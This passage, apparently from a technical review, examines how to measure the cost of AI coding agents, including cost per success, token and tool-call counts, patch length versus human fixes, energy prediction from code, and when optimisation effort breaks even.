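| Ordinary Claude Code | – | – | 96.2% |
| RTK | −1.3% | −2.7% | 96.4% |
| RTK-ML | −38.4% | +6.8% | 97.5% |
| Headroom | Not measured | +48.4% | 97.8% |

RTK-ML removed far more tool output than the other version of RTK, but it raised the total cost. One reason is that tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save at most about 1.3% of the total. The harness's instructions and tool descriptions accounted for about 75% of the cost.

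The agent also worked differently with RTK-ML, which gave it less to read. It spent less on searching but more on diagnosis, testing and repeated searches. In the part of the experiment that Weinberger and Hozez analysed turn by turn, its first edit came about one turn later. Each extra turn meant sending the whole conversation to the model again.

Across 100 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation between the reduction in tool output and the change in the bill was 0.15. If cutting output reliably saved money, the correlation would be negative. The result is weak evidence either way, because its uncertainty interval includes zero and 87 of the tasks had almost no reduction. The higher average bill for RTK-ML is stronger evidence that cutting output doesn't reliably save money.

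Both authors work for PointFive, which sells cost optimisation, and they configured all the set-ups themselves. The company may therefore have an interest in showing that token savings are a poor guide to cost. However, *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berkeley and Microsoft, found similarly mixed results for RTK, which raised the cost in 12 of the 30 combinations of project, agent and model tested.

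Tool output may account for a larger share of the cost in everyday use than in the benchmark. Weinberger and Hozez also analysed 41 interactive sessions with developers, in which the parts of the conversation that compression tools could shorten made up roughly 30% of the estimated cost, compared with 6% in the benchmark. Compression could therefore save more in those sessions, but the experiment did not test whether it would.

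### Cost per success

A low bill is worth little if the task fails. Cost per success accounts for this:

cost per success = total bill for all runs / number of successful runs.

The total cost has to include failed runs because they can be expensive. Li and colleagues examined 60 runs of an unmodified agent, and the ten that failed made up 17% of the runs but 32% of the spending. The average bill for a successful run would therefore understate the cost per success by 32%.

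Ranking by cost per success can reverse a ranking by tokens. In a smaller experiment, Weinberger and Hozez gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one attempt at each of 29 coding tasks in Go. The model received exact excerpts from the relevant files and broader context that was either complete or compressed.

| Context | Tokens | Cost per attempt | Tasks solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 347,231 | 1.00 | 5 | 1.00 |
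| Compressed | 276,531 | 0.83 | 2 | 2.08 |

Compared with the run with complete context, compression reduced the tokens by 20% and the cost per attempt by 17%, but it more than doubled the cost per success. The difference comes from only three tasks, so it could be due to chance, but it shows how cheaper attempts can raise the cost per success if more of them fail. A plausible reason for the failures is that the model had to copy exactly the lines it wanted to replace, and compression could alter or remove them.

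Prices can reverse the ranking too. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran models three times on each of 161 general office and workflow tasks, most of which did not involve coding. It divides the cost of all three runs by the share of tasks that the model solved every time, a stricter measure than ordinary cost per success.

| Model | Tokens per run | Cost per run | Solved all three times | Cost per task solved all three times |
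|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82,000 | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 89,000 | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 114,000 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 142,000 | $0.47 | 68.3% | $2.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 183,000 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 227,000 | $0.51 | 55.9% | $2.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 237,000 | $0.07 | 42.2% | $0.50 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 at a ninth of the price. It ranks last of the seven models by tokens but second by cost per reliably solved task. GPT-5.4 cost less per run than Opus 4.6, but its lower success rate cancelled the saving.

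Cost per success can favour a model or setting that solves only the easy tasks. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran two models on 25 difficult issues at three effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and effort | Solved, of 25 | Cost per success | Approximate total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 12 | $1.76 | $21 |
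| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 19 | $2.32 | $44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra high | 17 | $3.00 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 17 | $0.75 | $13 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 18 | $1.89 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 16 | $3.62 | $58 |

For Sonnet 5, low effort has the lowest cost per success, but high effort solves seven more issues for about $23 more, or $3.28 each. That is worth paying if an unsolved issue takes an engineer an hour. For Opus 5, high effort solves one more issue than low effort for about $21 more, and that difference could easily be chance.

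Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off on 277 issues. Low effort cut costs by 31% to 46%, depending on the agent and model, but lowered the success rate by 3.6 to 10.3 percentage points. A tester should therefore report the success rate alongside the cost per success and calculate what each additional success costs.

### Repeated work and variation between runs

Bai and colleagues studied why one agent spends more than another, which cost per success doesn't show. They analyzed their own runs, in which every model attempted each software issue four times.

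When the same model ran four times on the same issue, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. With a twofold spread, a single run will often differ from the average for that issue by about a third. One run each on one issue is therefore almost no evidence of which of two models uses fewer tokens. Over 100 issues with similar token use, the error in the average falls to about 3%.

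Token use also varies between issues in ways that are hard to predict. Experts sorted issues by how long they would take a developer, and 6.7% of those expected to take less than 15 minutes took more tokens than the average issue expected to take over an hour. Models also predict their own token use poorly. Comparisons between models therefore need to use exactly the same tasks.

Spending more on an issue did not reliably improve the result. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on an issue by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second-cheapest, then levelled off, peaking at an intermediate cost. Because the comparison is between runs on the same issue, differences in difficulty between issues do not explain this pattern. But a run may have become expensive because it was already going badly.

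In the expensive runs, agents went back to view or edit the same file many more times. Even on the 230 issues that every model solved, repeats made up about half of the file actions by the models that used the most tokens, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed and edited files less often and repeated themselves less.

Some repetition is useful, since an agent may need to read a file again after changing it. A better measure counts only actions repeated when nothing relevant has changed, such as opening an unchanged file again or rerunning tests that have already passed. Weinberger and Hozez use rules like these in their study of prompts.

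Sepidband and colleagues found that, on issues from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, about two thirds of the tokens Claude Code used with Haiku 4.5 came after the first substantial edit, as the agent reread code, inspected its changes and ran tests. Their results with FlowPlan provide some evidence that agents can do without much of this work. Across the benchmark, the agent used less than half as many tokens with FlowPlan, with no significant change in the share of issues solved. In one case, the ordinary agent took 50 model calls and 2.7 million tokens, while the agent with FlowPlan solved the same issue in 17 calls and 530,000 tokens.

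### What tool calls miss

Tool calls are easy to count, and each one usually leads to another turn, but one call can return a single line or the contents of 50 files. Suppose a conversation already has 20,000 tokens in the cache. At the prices in the four-turn example, one call that returns 50,000 tokens adds about 32 cents of input cost on the next turn. Ten calls that return 500 tokens each add about 14 cents over ten turns, less than half as much.

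The harness also affects what counts as a call. DeepSeek Harness, for example, has a mode that lets the model use several tools through one outer call, and only the final result enters the conversation. Switching to that mode could lower the number of recorded calls without reducing the work the tools do.

Weinberger and Hozez's study of prompts shows more directly that a count of tool calls can miss increases in reasoning tokens. They gave seven models 24 small coding tasks, with 18 versions of the instructions. They then retested the main results for six of the models on eight tasks they had set aside. On those tasks, asking a model to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one multiplied its reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, depending on the model. Across a larger set of runs, the request did not raise the success rate, which was 95.2% with it and 96.5% without it.

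The models mostly explored the extra approaches in their reasoning, without making more edits. Runs in which the model developed one solution and then discarded it had a median cost about 1.9 times that of runs with no discarded solution, but the median number of tool calls rose only from seven to eight. A tester who counted only tool calls would have missed almost all of the extra cost.

Redundant checking raised both measures. Weinberger and Hozez had a language model read the reasoning from 2,801 runs and count how often the agent checked something it had already established. The judging model could not see which instructions the agent had received.

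| Redundant checks | Runs | Median cost | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,585 | 1.00 | 6 |
| One | 835 | 1.48 | 8 |
| Two | 168 | 2.36 | 9 |
| Three or more | 213 | 18.25 | 15 |

Runs with three or more redundant checks had 2.5 times as many tool calls as runs with none, and cost 18 times as much. Tool calls rose with cost here, but counting them greatly understates the difference in cost.

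Redundant checking probably did not cause the whole eighteenfold gap. The runs came from two harnesses, Claude Code and PI.DEV, and Claude Code both tested more and cost more. The costs also exclude the discount for caching, and including it would probably narrow the gap. The controlled comparison of prompts is better evidence that redundant checking adds tool calls. When instructed to be "absolutely confident" and to verify the change repeatedly, the model made about 1.75 more calls after the visible tests had passed.

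Reducing checks can also cause failures. One set of instructions told the model to make the smallest sufficient change and "stop as soon as the acceptance criteria pass". On well-specified tasks, the instructions did not reduce diagnosis, final testing or success rates. But on a task with an ambiguous specification, Claude Sonnet 5 failed hidden tests in three of five runs with the instructions and in none of five without them.

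In the failed runs, the agent passed the visible tests but never opened the project file that stated the missing requirements. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. The failures still show why a low number of calls is not good in itself, since one more call to open that file could have prevented them.

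### The model, the harness and the price list

Cost per success is the best session-level measure for whoever pays the bill, provided it includes failed runs, uses the provider's actual charges and is reported with the success rate. However, it combines the effects of the model, the harness and the price list.

The harness can affect cost more than the model does. In their study of prompts, Weinberger and Hozez ran the same models on the same tasks in Claude Code and PI.DEV. Claude Code's fixed instructions and tool descriptions were 12 to 15 times as long as PI.DEV's, and its sessions took two to seven times as many turns. Its cost per success was 5 to 30 times as high, although the success rates were similar. The tasks were small, so the fixed instructions made up an unusually large part of the cost, and the gap would probably narrow on longer tasks.

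A tester who runs a model in only one harness may also attribute to the model costs that come from the harness's default settings. A program that adjusted reasoning effort to the task cut Claude Sonnet 5's bill by 75% in DeepSeek Harness but by only about 19% in Claude Code. The saving was larger in DeepSeek Harness because it set reasoning effort high on every request by default.

In Li and colleagues' initial runs, agents received descriptions of 23 tools on every turn, although no project used more than seven. When the researchers removed tools that seemed unnecessary, Claude Code's bill fell by 13% with one model and 18% with another. These savings came from changing the harness, so they are not evidence that either model had become more careful.

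To compare models, a tester should run them on the same tasks in the same harness, with comparable effort settings, and report each type of token separately so that anyone can recalculate the costs using a common price list. In Ye and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 cost less than a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 per reliably solved task, but used about 3.5 times as many tokens. It cost less because of its lower price per token, which the provider could change without changing the model.

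Tokens are not fully comparable between models, even with a common price list, because models split text into tokens differently. PI.DEV's fixed instructions and tool descriptions came to 1,147 tokens for one model and 1,642 for another, 43% more for the same text.

Some differences between models are likely to remain after these adjustments. Bai and colleagues ran all their models in the same harness and still found stable differences in token use, though these could be fixed tendencies rather than responses to cost.

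The 100 issues that every model failed are more informative, because the extra tokens used on them did not produce a solution. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens per issue on these than on the issues that every model solved, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 500,000 more. A model that is careful about cost should use fewer tokens when further work is unlikely to help, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came closer to this than Kimi-K2 did. But they may have stopped because they wrongly assessed the issue as solved. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to check whether the agent reported being stuck or claimed success.

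## When a cost measure only tracks length

Lines of code, tokens and changed lines are easy to count, and each tends to rise with some kind of cost, so it is hard to notice when a measure is following length rather than cost. A test with two parts can expose the problem:

- If someone lengthens the code without adding to the cost, the measure should stay the same.
- If the cost changes while the length stays the same, the measure should change.

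A cost measure has to specify whether it means the cost of generating the code or the cost of running it. A comment adds nothing to the cost of running a Python program, because Python ignores comments, but the user still pays for the tokens in the comment.

### Four versions of one function

Suppose a company has a list of new e-mail addresses and wants to know which of them are already in an old list. A short function does the job:

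```python
def known(new, old):
    return [a for a in new if a in old]
```

A longer one does the same work, with extra text that doesn't affect the result (padding):

```python
def find_known(new_addresses, old_addresses):
    """Return the new addresses that are already on file."""
    # Keep the addresses in the order in which they arrived.
    matches = [
        address
        for address in new_addresses
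        if address in old_addresses
    ]
    return matches
```

Both functions compare each new address with the old ones, one at a time. With 10,000 addresses in each list and no matches, that takes 100 million comparisons, or two seconds at the speed assumed for the duplicate finder.

Adding the line `old = set(old)` at the start of the short function removes most of this work. A set looks up entries as quickly as a dictionary does. The function now stores 10,000 addresses and looks up 10,000, which takes about a millisecond. The same change works in the long function.

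| Version | Lines | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, expensive | 2 | 100 million | 2 seconds |
| Short, cheap | 3 | 20,000 | about 1 millisecond |
| Long, expensive | 9 | 100 million | 2 seconds |
| Long, cheap | 10 | 20,000 | about 1 millisecond |

Processor time passes both parts of the test, while a line count fails both. Padding raises the line count from two to nine without changing the processor time, and adding the line that removes almost all the work also raises the count. For a strict comparison at equal length, a tester can add `old = list(old)` to the short, slow version. The two short versions then have three lines each and differ by one word, but one takes about 2,000 times as long as the other.

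Cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, is the same for all four versions, so it passes the first part of the test and fails the second. A constant score would do the same, so a measure has to pass both parts.

No measure that uses only the function's text can pass in every case. Even the two-line version is fast if the caller gives `known` a set instead of a list, and its text is the same either way.

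The test also works on transcripts. A total token count fails the second part because it counts a token reread from the cache the same as a token the model writes, although the written token costs 50 times as much at the prices used earlier.

### Comparing at equal length

Testers rarely have such neat sets of versions. With programs from real models, they can match programs by length or adjust for length statistically.

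A length-matched comparison pairs programs that solve the same task and are nearly the same length, say within 10%, and compares the costs within each pair. This requires no assumption about how cost varies with length. But it discards every task on which one model wrote much more than the other, and the models may differ most on those tasks.

Regression on length uses all the programs. For two models, A and B, the tester fits

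log(cost) = task effect + β × log(lines) + γ × M,

where M is 1 if model B wrote the program and 0 if model A did. The task effect allows for some tasks being costlier than others, β describes how steeply cost rises with length, and γ is the difference between the models that remains at equal length.

Suppose B's programs are 50% longer than A's on the same tasks and take 30% more processor time. If β is 0.65, the extra length alone predicts 1.5^0.65 = 1.30 times the processor time, which accounts for the whole gap, so γ is zero. If β is zero, as it would be if the extra lines were all comments, length explains none of the 30% gap.

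Whoever runs B's code pays 30% more in both cases. If its extra lines do needless work, adjusting for length hides that waste. Likewise, adjusting a session's bill for the number of tokens would remove much of what the user pays. Adjusting for length helps check whether a measure reflects anything besides length, but a buyer still needs the unadjusted bill.

Length can also reflect what a program does. If B's code is longer because it handles malformed addresses and A's doesn't, no adjustment makes the comparison fair.

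### Predicting energy from the text

Measuring energy takes a controlled machine and many runs, so researchers have tried to predict it from static features, which are properties of the source code such as its number of lines, loops and function calls. They judge the predictions by R², the share of the variation in energy that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

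Imran, Stoico and Malavolta (2026), in *Static Metrics Are Insufficient*, extracted 33 static features from 2,786 Java methods and measured each method's energy use with a profiler while the programs ran. They trained eleven kinds of statistical model on the 265 methods that had complete measurements and a recorded energy above zero. Using static features alone, the best model achieved an R² of only 0.005. Adding each method's execution time raised this to 0.45.

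Even that leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of this is probably measurement error, because the profiler took a reading once a millisecond and could miss short calls or assign their energy to the wrong method. The length of a method's name was among the more influential features, although it has no direct effect on energy. Name length may reflect programming style, or its influence may be an accident of the small sample.

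In *EnCoDe*, Goyal, Matathammal and Vaidhyanathan (2026) predicted the energy use of Python code from static features alone, with an R² of 0.75. They divided programs into more than 8,000 blocks, such as functions, loops and conditionals, and ran each block 1,000 times in a row so that the energy used was large enough to measure. Features that count elements of the code gave an R² of 0.72 on their own, while complexity measures gave only 0.067.

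The most influential single feature was operator density, the share of code elements that are operators such as `+` or `>`, and padding a block with more elements can lower its density. The result for counts therefore doesn't justify using size as a stand-in for energy. Goyal and colleagues conclude that "No single metric is a proxy for Energy".

Imran and colleagues attribute the gap between the two results to what each team measured. Goyal and colleagues ran every block by itself on fixed inputs, so their figures cover a single run of that block. In the Java experiment, a method's energy also depended on how often the rest of the program called it, and with what data. For example, a method with the same text could use a millionth of a joule if the program calls it once and a whole joule if the program calls it a million times.

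The blocks' energy use also ranged from about 0.00002 joules to 748. In one example, a function containing a loop used 0.077 joules and the `if` statement inside the loop used 0.0000014. A model that could only tell loops from single conditions would explain some of that variation. The best model's predictions were still off by an average of 172%, partly because small errors on tiny blocks count as large percentages. That may be accurate enough to find the parts of a program that use the most energy, which is the study's aim, but not to choose between two similar versions of a function.

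Wang, Li and Tan (2026) cover that harder comparison in *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring*. They measured energy use before and after 481 real commits (saved sets of changes to a project) that refactored code, meaning they reorganised it without changing what it does. Energy use changed significantly in only 36 of them (7.5%), but in two thirds of those it changed by at least 10%. Neither statistical models nor a language model could reliably identify the commits that increased energy use, even with information about the code's size and complexity and the changes made. Only 15 commits increased it, so the statistical models had few examples to learn from.

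The researchers also tested small examples of individual refactorings on inputs of 100 to a million items. One replaced a loop with a chain of operations on a Java stream, a common way to process a list. The new version used 12% more energy on 1,000 items and 27% more on 100,000. Prediction errors as large as those in EnCoDe would obscure such a difference.

In the small examples, the effect of 45.3% of refactorings on energy use depended on input size. A refactoring might increase energy use at one size and make no significant difference at another. A prediction based only on the code's text would be the same at every size, so for these refactorings it would be wrong at some sizes. For the real commits, Wang, Li and Tan measured energy use while running the projects' own tests. Those tests may run the changed code only briefly, in which case the 7.5% figure understates how often refactoring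 affects energy use in practice.

### Patches longer than the human fix

A patch is a set of code changes meant to fix a problem. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches from 28 automatic repair systems with the human fixes for the same issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. All 28 systems changed more lines than the humans did, and the median system changed 122% more.

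Some of the excess length comes from files that aren't part of the finished program. Several systems left test files or scripts for reproducing the bug in their patches, and the four systems with the longest patches did this most often. They would have looked much less verbose if they had removed these files before submitting the patch.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed new files, tests and anything that wasn't Python before comparing patch lengths. More than 15% of each model's successful patches were still over 1.5 times as long as the human fix, and newer models tended to write longer patches. The researchers then had two language models label the causes of the extra length, and a patch could have more than one.

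| Cause | Share of longer patches | Possible effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same fix in more code than necessary | about 60% | More to review; running cost may not change |
| Changes beyond the request | 50–65% | More to review and test |
| Extra checks and error handling | 20–30% | More to review, but may prevent failures |
| Extra comments and documentation | 20–30% | More to read; no running cost |
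| Unneeded abstractions | about 10% | More to understand and maintain |

The judging models were instructed to assume that the human patch was the minimal, optimal solution, so they would tend to count an extra check as excess even if it prevented a crash the human had overlooked. The percentages measure how agents' patches differ from human ones, and only some of those differences are waste.

The two teams disagree about whether better systems write longer patches. Luo and colleagues found that patches from the 12 highest-ranked systems averaged 223% longer than the human fixes, compared with 118% for the 12 lowest-ranked. Wang, Yang and colleagues found little relationship between a model's success rate and the length of its patches. They ran all their models in the same harness, whereas Luo and colleagues compared whole systems, some of which repeatedly revised their patches and produced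 much longer ones. The pattern Luo and colleagues found may therefore come from the design of the systems rather than the ability of the models.

Asking for brevity seemed to make little difference. Systems whose instructions asked for minimal changes exceeded the human fixes by 209%, compared with 191% for systems with no such instruction. These were different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

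Shortening the patches afterwards gives better evidence that some of the length was unnecessary. Luo and colleagues trained a small model to shorten patches from four systems. It cut the average excess from 242% to 4%, and the shortened patches solved about as many issues as before, or more. When they asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten the same patches without special training, each system lost between 29 and 44 solved issues. Shortening a patch can remove either padding or the fix itself, and both would count as improvements if the measure were the number of changed lines.

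A patch can also change more lines while adding less complexity. Patches from Composio, one of the 28 systems, changed 89% more lines than the human fixes but added 63% less cyclomatic complexity. Replacing 20 lines of nested conditions with 20 plain ones, for example, counts as 40 changed lines but makes the code simpler. The median system, however, added 44% more complexity than the human fixes, so longer patches usually left more complicated code.

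The complexity figures for individual systems are less reliable than the medians. Each is the change in complexity from the agent's patch divided by the change from the human's, so it can be very large when the human fix hardly affected complexity.

### What longer code costs

Verbosity itself costs money. If a patch has 100 unnecessary lines and a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour at $60 an hour, the extra lines add $20 to the review. Writing them costs only 2.5 cents, at ten tokens a line and $25 per million output tokens, so a session bill would include almost none of the expense.

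Later agents may have to read the same lines. If those 1,000 tokens enter a 50-turn session on the first turn, they cost about three cents at the prices used earlier, or about $31 over 1,000 such sessions. Lines in a file that agents rarely open cost far less, so the total depends on the extra code's location as well as its length.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested whether the cleanliness of existing code affects an agent's token use. They built six pairs of projects that behaved the same but differed in cleanliness, which they judged by the number of problems SonarQube reported. Agents created three of the pairs by degrading a clean project and three by cleaning up a messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner version of a project and ten times on the messier one, for 660 runs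 in total.

The agent succeeded about equally often on both versions. On the cleaner ones, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. Fewer tokens may not mean a lower bill, because Trivedi and Schmitt counted cached and uncached input together.

The effect on tokens is small compared with the variation between runs. On six control tasks, in code that was the same in both versions, the agent used 3.8% more input tokens in the cleaner projects. That difference must come from noise or the surrounding code, and it is more than half the size of the overall saving. The cleaner version needed fewer input tokens on 16 of the other 27 tasks and more on 11. Both authors work for SonarQube's maker, which has an interest in the result.

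Shorter code does not explain the largest savings. In one pair, the cleaner version had 19% more lines of code, excluding comments, yet the agent used 29% fewer input tokens on it. In another project, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that called about ten named helpers. The files were no shorter, but on one task the agent could search for the helper it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens.

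Trivedi and Schmitt also checked whether comments had distorted the results. In one pair, the cleaner version had about 8,200 more comment lines than the messy one, and the agent used 1.2% more input tokens on it. After they made the comments in both versions nearly equal, the agent used 18% fewer on the cleaner version. When they also adjusted for the length of the files the agent read, the saving shrank to 13%, which suggests that shorter files accounted for about five of the 18 percentage points. These figures are rough because the agent ran each task only five times on each version.

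### Token spend and finished work

Some companies judge their engineers by how many tokens they use, assuming that those who use more produce more. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, tested this assumption at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They compared the token use of 404 engineers with their commits over five weeks in the summer of 2026.

When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits, so they used about 1.8 times as many tokens per commit. The researchers also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Depending on the group, a week at the 90th percentile of token use involved between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as a week at the 10th percentile.

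These figures don't prove that the extra tokens were wasted. Commits can differ greatly in value, and commit counts leave out reviewing, planning and research. In a company survey, technical staff reported uses other than writing code in 89% of their evaluations of an agent. The engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so a difficult week could have both raised their token use and reduced their commits.

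Ranking the engineers by tokens gave almost the same order as ranking them by the credits the company was charged, with a correlation of 0.97. Tokens were a poor guide to cost in the experiments on compression tools, probably because the differences in token use were much smaller there. Differences in price per token can easily reverse the 20% gap between two versions of a harness, but they can hardly reverse the 71-fold gap between a heavy and a light user at JetBrains.

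The length of what the agents wrote had almost no effect on the token totals. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens to the model as it received, so generated text made up about 0.25% of a typical call's tokens. Halving that text would reduce the call's token count by about an eighth of a percent. It would cut the bill by a larger percentage, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. If all the input came from the cache, at the prices used earlier, generated text would account for about 11% of the call's cost. A terse model can therefore save some money with almost no change in its token total, unless its shorter replies also lead to fewer turns.

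### The measures compared

The table lists the bill that each measure predicts and what happens to the measure when the code or transcript gets longer.

| Measure | Bill it predicts | Exposure to length |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time, memory and energy on realistic inputs | Running cost, directly | Padding has no effect |
| Speed score against a reference solution, such as eff@k | Running cost, roughly; treats all very slow programs alike | Padding has no effect |
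| Energy predicted from static features | Running cost, poorly for similar versions of the same code | Varies with the features |
| Bill for paid services at a stated volume | Running cost, directly if the stand-in is realistic | Source length has no effect; text sent to a model rightly counts |
| Warnings about costly habits in calls to models | Running cost, weakly | More code gives more chances for a warning |
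| Usage bounds from a cloud configuration | Running cost, if the request counts are right | Padding has no effect |
| Open handles gained per call | Failures of long-running programs | Padding has no effect |
| Number of leaks | Failures, weakly | Longer programs may open more resources |
| Leaks per million lines | Failures, weakly | Severe: padding improves the score |
| Release rate | Failures, weakly; mainly describes a habit | Padding has no effect |
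| Files, processes and machines left behind | Hourly charges and clean-up work | Little |
| Number of packages, or share of tasks with an unnecessary one | Maintenance, weakly | Reversed: writing more code by hand can improve the score |
| Phantom rate, bloat rate and inflation ratio | Maintenance, weakly | Code length has little effect, but a longer manifest can change the phantom rate and inflation ratio |
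| Installed size and loading time of packages | Storage and start-up cost | Hand-written replacements can improve the score |
| Lines of code or changed lines | Review and maintenance, partly | Complete: the measure is a length |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Maintenance, partly | Comments have no effect, but larger programs usually score higher |
| Total tokens | Session cost, only for large differences | Direct, and mostly from text the model rereads |
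| Tool calls | Session cost, weakly | Little, but the count misses long reasoning |
| Cost per success | Session cost, directly | Length counts only as far as the provider charges for it |

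## When effort spent on cheaper code pays for itself

An agent can keep the session cost low by stopping at its first working version, but this may leave slow code behind. Tuning the same code for an hour may save so little per run that the savings never cover the cost of the tokens.

The break-even point is the number of runs after which the savings repay the cost of optimising:

N* = E / (e_old − e_new).

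E is the energy spent on optimising, and e_old and e_new are the energy one run uses before and after. The formula also works in dollars. If the new version uses at least as much energy as the old one, there is no break-even point.

### From 318 joules to 2.6

In *When Faster Isn't Greener*, Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy (2025) had five open models optimise programs for 118 small tasks, using eight methods. In one case, optimisation cut a program's energy use from 318 joules per run to 2.6, saving 315.4 joules each time. They put the break-even point at 74 runs, which implies that the optimisation itself used about 74 × 315.4 = 23,300 joules, or 6.5 watt-hours. A job that runs hourly would save that much energy in about three days.

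Few programs offer such a large saving. The same model and method used 52.6 watt-hours per optimisation on average, and even this program would need 600 runs to save that much energy. Although the combination roughly halved energy use, it took an average of 220,324 runs to break even, because most of the programs were so small that halving their energy use saved less than a joule per run.

Optimising for longer often made the balance worse:

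| Method | Energy after two rounds | Break-even point | Energy after four rounds | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in very short notes | 0.94 Wh | 63,086 | 1.09 Wh | 63,586 |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 1.45 Wh | 173,683 | 2.39 Wh | 381,912 |
| Model writes ten versions, tester keeps the fastest | 3.81 Wh | 155,938 | 6.31 Wh | 310,219 |
| Model varies and recombines its best ideas | 10.18 Wh | 65,100 | 18.19 Wh | 138,997 |

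With the method in the bottom row, the programs used 34% less energy than the originals after two rounds, but only 21% less after four. Running the last two rounds used another 8 watt-hours.

These averages leave out optimisations that increased energy use, because they never break even. With the short-notes method, 63% of the final programs were correct, and about 80% of the correct ones were more efficient than the original, so only about half of the attempts produced a usable saving. Someone deciding whether to optimise also has to count the energy used by the other half, which could double the number of runs needed to break even.

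### Choosing the baseline

Coignion and colleagues measured savings against the model's own first draft. A model that writes very wasteful drafts can therefore reach a low break-even point without ever writing good code. One draft used 318 joules, about 120 times as much as the final version.

*Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) instead used human solutions as the baseline. It tested 11 open models on 1,000 LeetCode problems, with four settings for each model, making 44 configurations. Each model wrote a draft and then revised it five times, using measurements of where the program used time and memory.

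In 38 of the 44 configurations, the final programs used 6% to 638% more energy than the human solutions, so no number of runs can recover the energy used for optimisation. The other six configurations saved only 0.02 to 0.06 joules per run, and their median break-even point was about 210,000 runs per problem. In three of the six, fewer than 13% of the programs were correct.

Qwen3.5-27B, one of the more useful configurations, used 6.4 million joules and solved about 800 problems, or 8,000 joules per solved problem. Its programs saved about 0.05 joules per run, so each would have to run roughly 160,000 times to save 8,000 joules.

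In the same experiment, revising the models' own drafts reduced energy use in 34 of the 44 configurations, and the average saving was 0.09 joules per run. If optimising a program takes 2,200 joules, it recovers that energy relative to the draft after about 24,000 runs. It never does so relative to the human solution, because the revised programs still used an average of 0.36 joules more than the human ones.

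The right baseline depends on the decision. If a slow program is already in use and nobody else is going to improve it, the improved version should be compared with that program, and the energy used to write the slow one no longer matters. Leaving that energy out can make a big difference. In Coignion and colleagues' totals for the short-notes method, the first draft accounts for 0.79 of the 1.09 watt-hours.

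A company choosing between a model and a programmer should compare the model's code with the programmer's and include the cost of the programmer's time. Emami and colleagues counted no cost for writing the human solutions. Including it would not make the 38 configurations cheaper at high volume, because their programs cost more per run than the human solutions, but it could make the model cheaper for code that runs only a few times.

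Their baseline is also demanding because, like Islam and colleagues, they used top-rated human solutions. The largest overheads are hard to explain. In the configuration with the 638% overhead, the programs ran about 5% faster than the human solutions but used seven times as much energy. The programs may have kept more processor cores busy, or the two averages may cover different programs. Both experiments used fairly small open models, so their break-even points may not apply to the leading commercial models.

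### Whole applications

Optimising larger programs can break even much sooner because each run saves more. *SysLLMatic (2025)* describes a system that uses a language model to optimise complete Java applications. The energy saved matched the energy used for optimisation after 226 runs of BioJava, which processes biological data, and after 2,442 runs of ZXing, which reads barcodes. At 50 runs a day, that takes five days for BioJava and about seven weeks for ZXing.

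These figures are based on an assumed 0.3 watt-hours per request to the model. Published estimates range from 0.24 to 4.32 watt-hours, and the highest would raise the break-even points to about 3,250 and 35,000 runs.

Whether the effort pays for itself also depends on which resource the owner pays for. The new version of BioJava spreads its work over several processor cores, so it finishes 3.6 times as fast and uses less than half the energy. But it uses more than twice as many processor cycles, so an owner who pays for each second of processor time used would probably pay more for each run.

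On ZXing, standard compiler settings improved performance more than the language model did, and they take almost no effort to switch on. An owner who can use those settings should treat them as the baseline and count only what the model saves beyond them.

### Three dollars of agent time

Suppose an agent spends an extra $3 on tokens to save 0.2 processor-seconds per run. The amount is realistic: in *SysLLMatic*, a Codex agent cost between $1.43 and $5.51 per application. If processor time costs $0.00002 a second, each run saves $0.000004, and the break-even point is

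3 / 0.000004 = 750,000 runs.

If a script is used only once, almost all of the $3 spent on making it cheaper to run is wasted. An hourly job would take 86 years to save $3. A service that handles two million calls a day would save that much in nine hours and about $2,900 in a year.

By contrast, fixing the slow duplicate finder saves 800 seconds, or 1.6 cents, per run, so the 22-cent repair session pays for itself after 14 runs.

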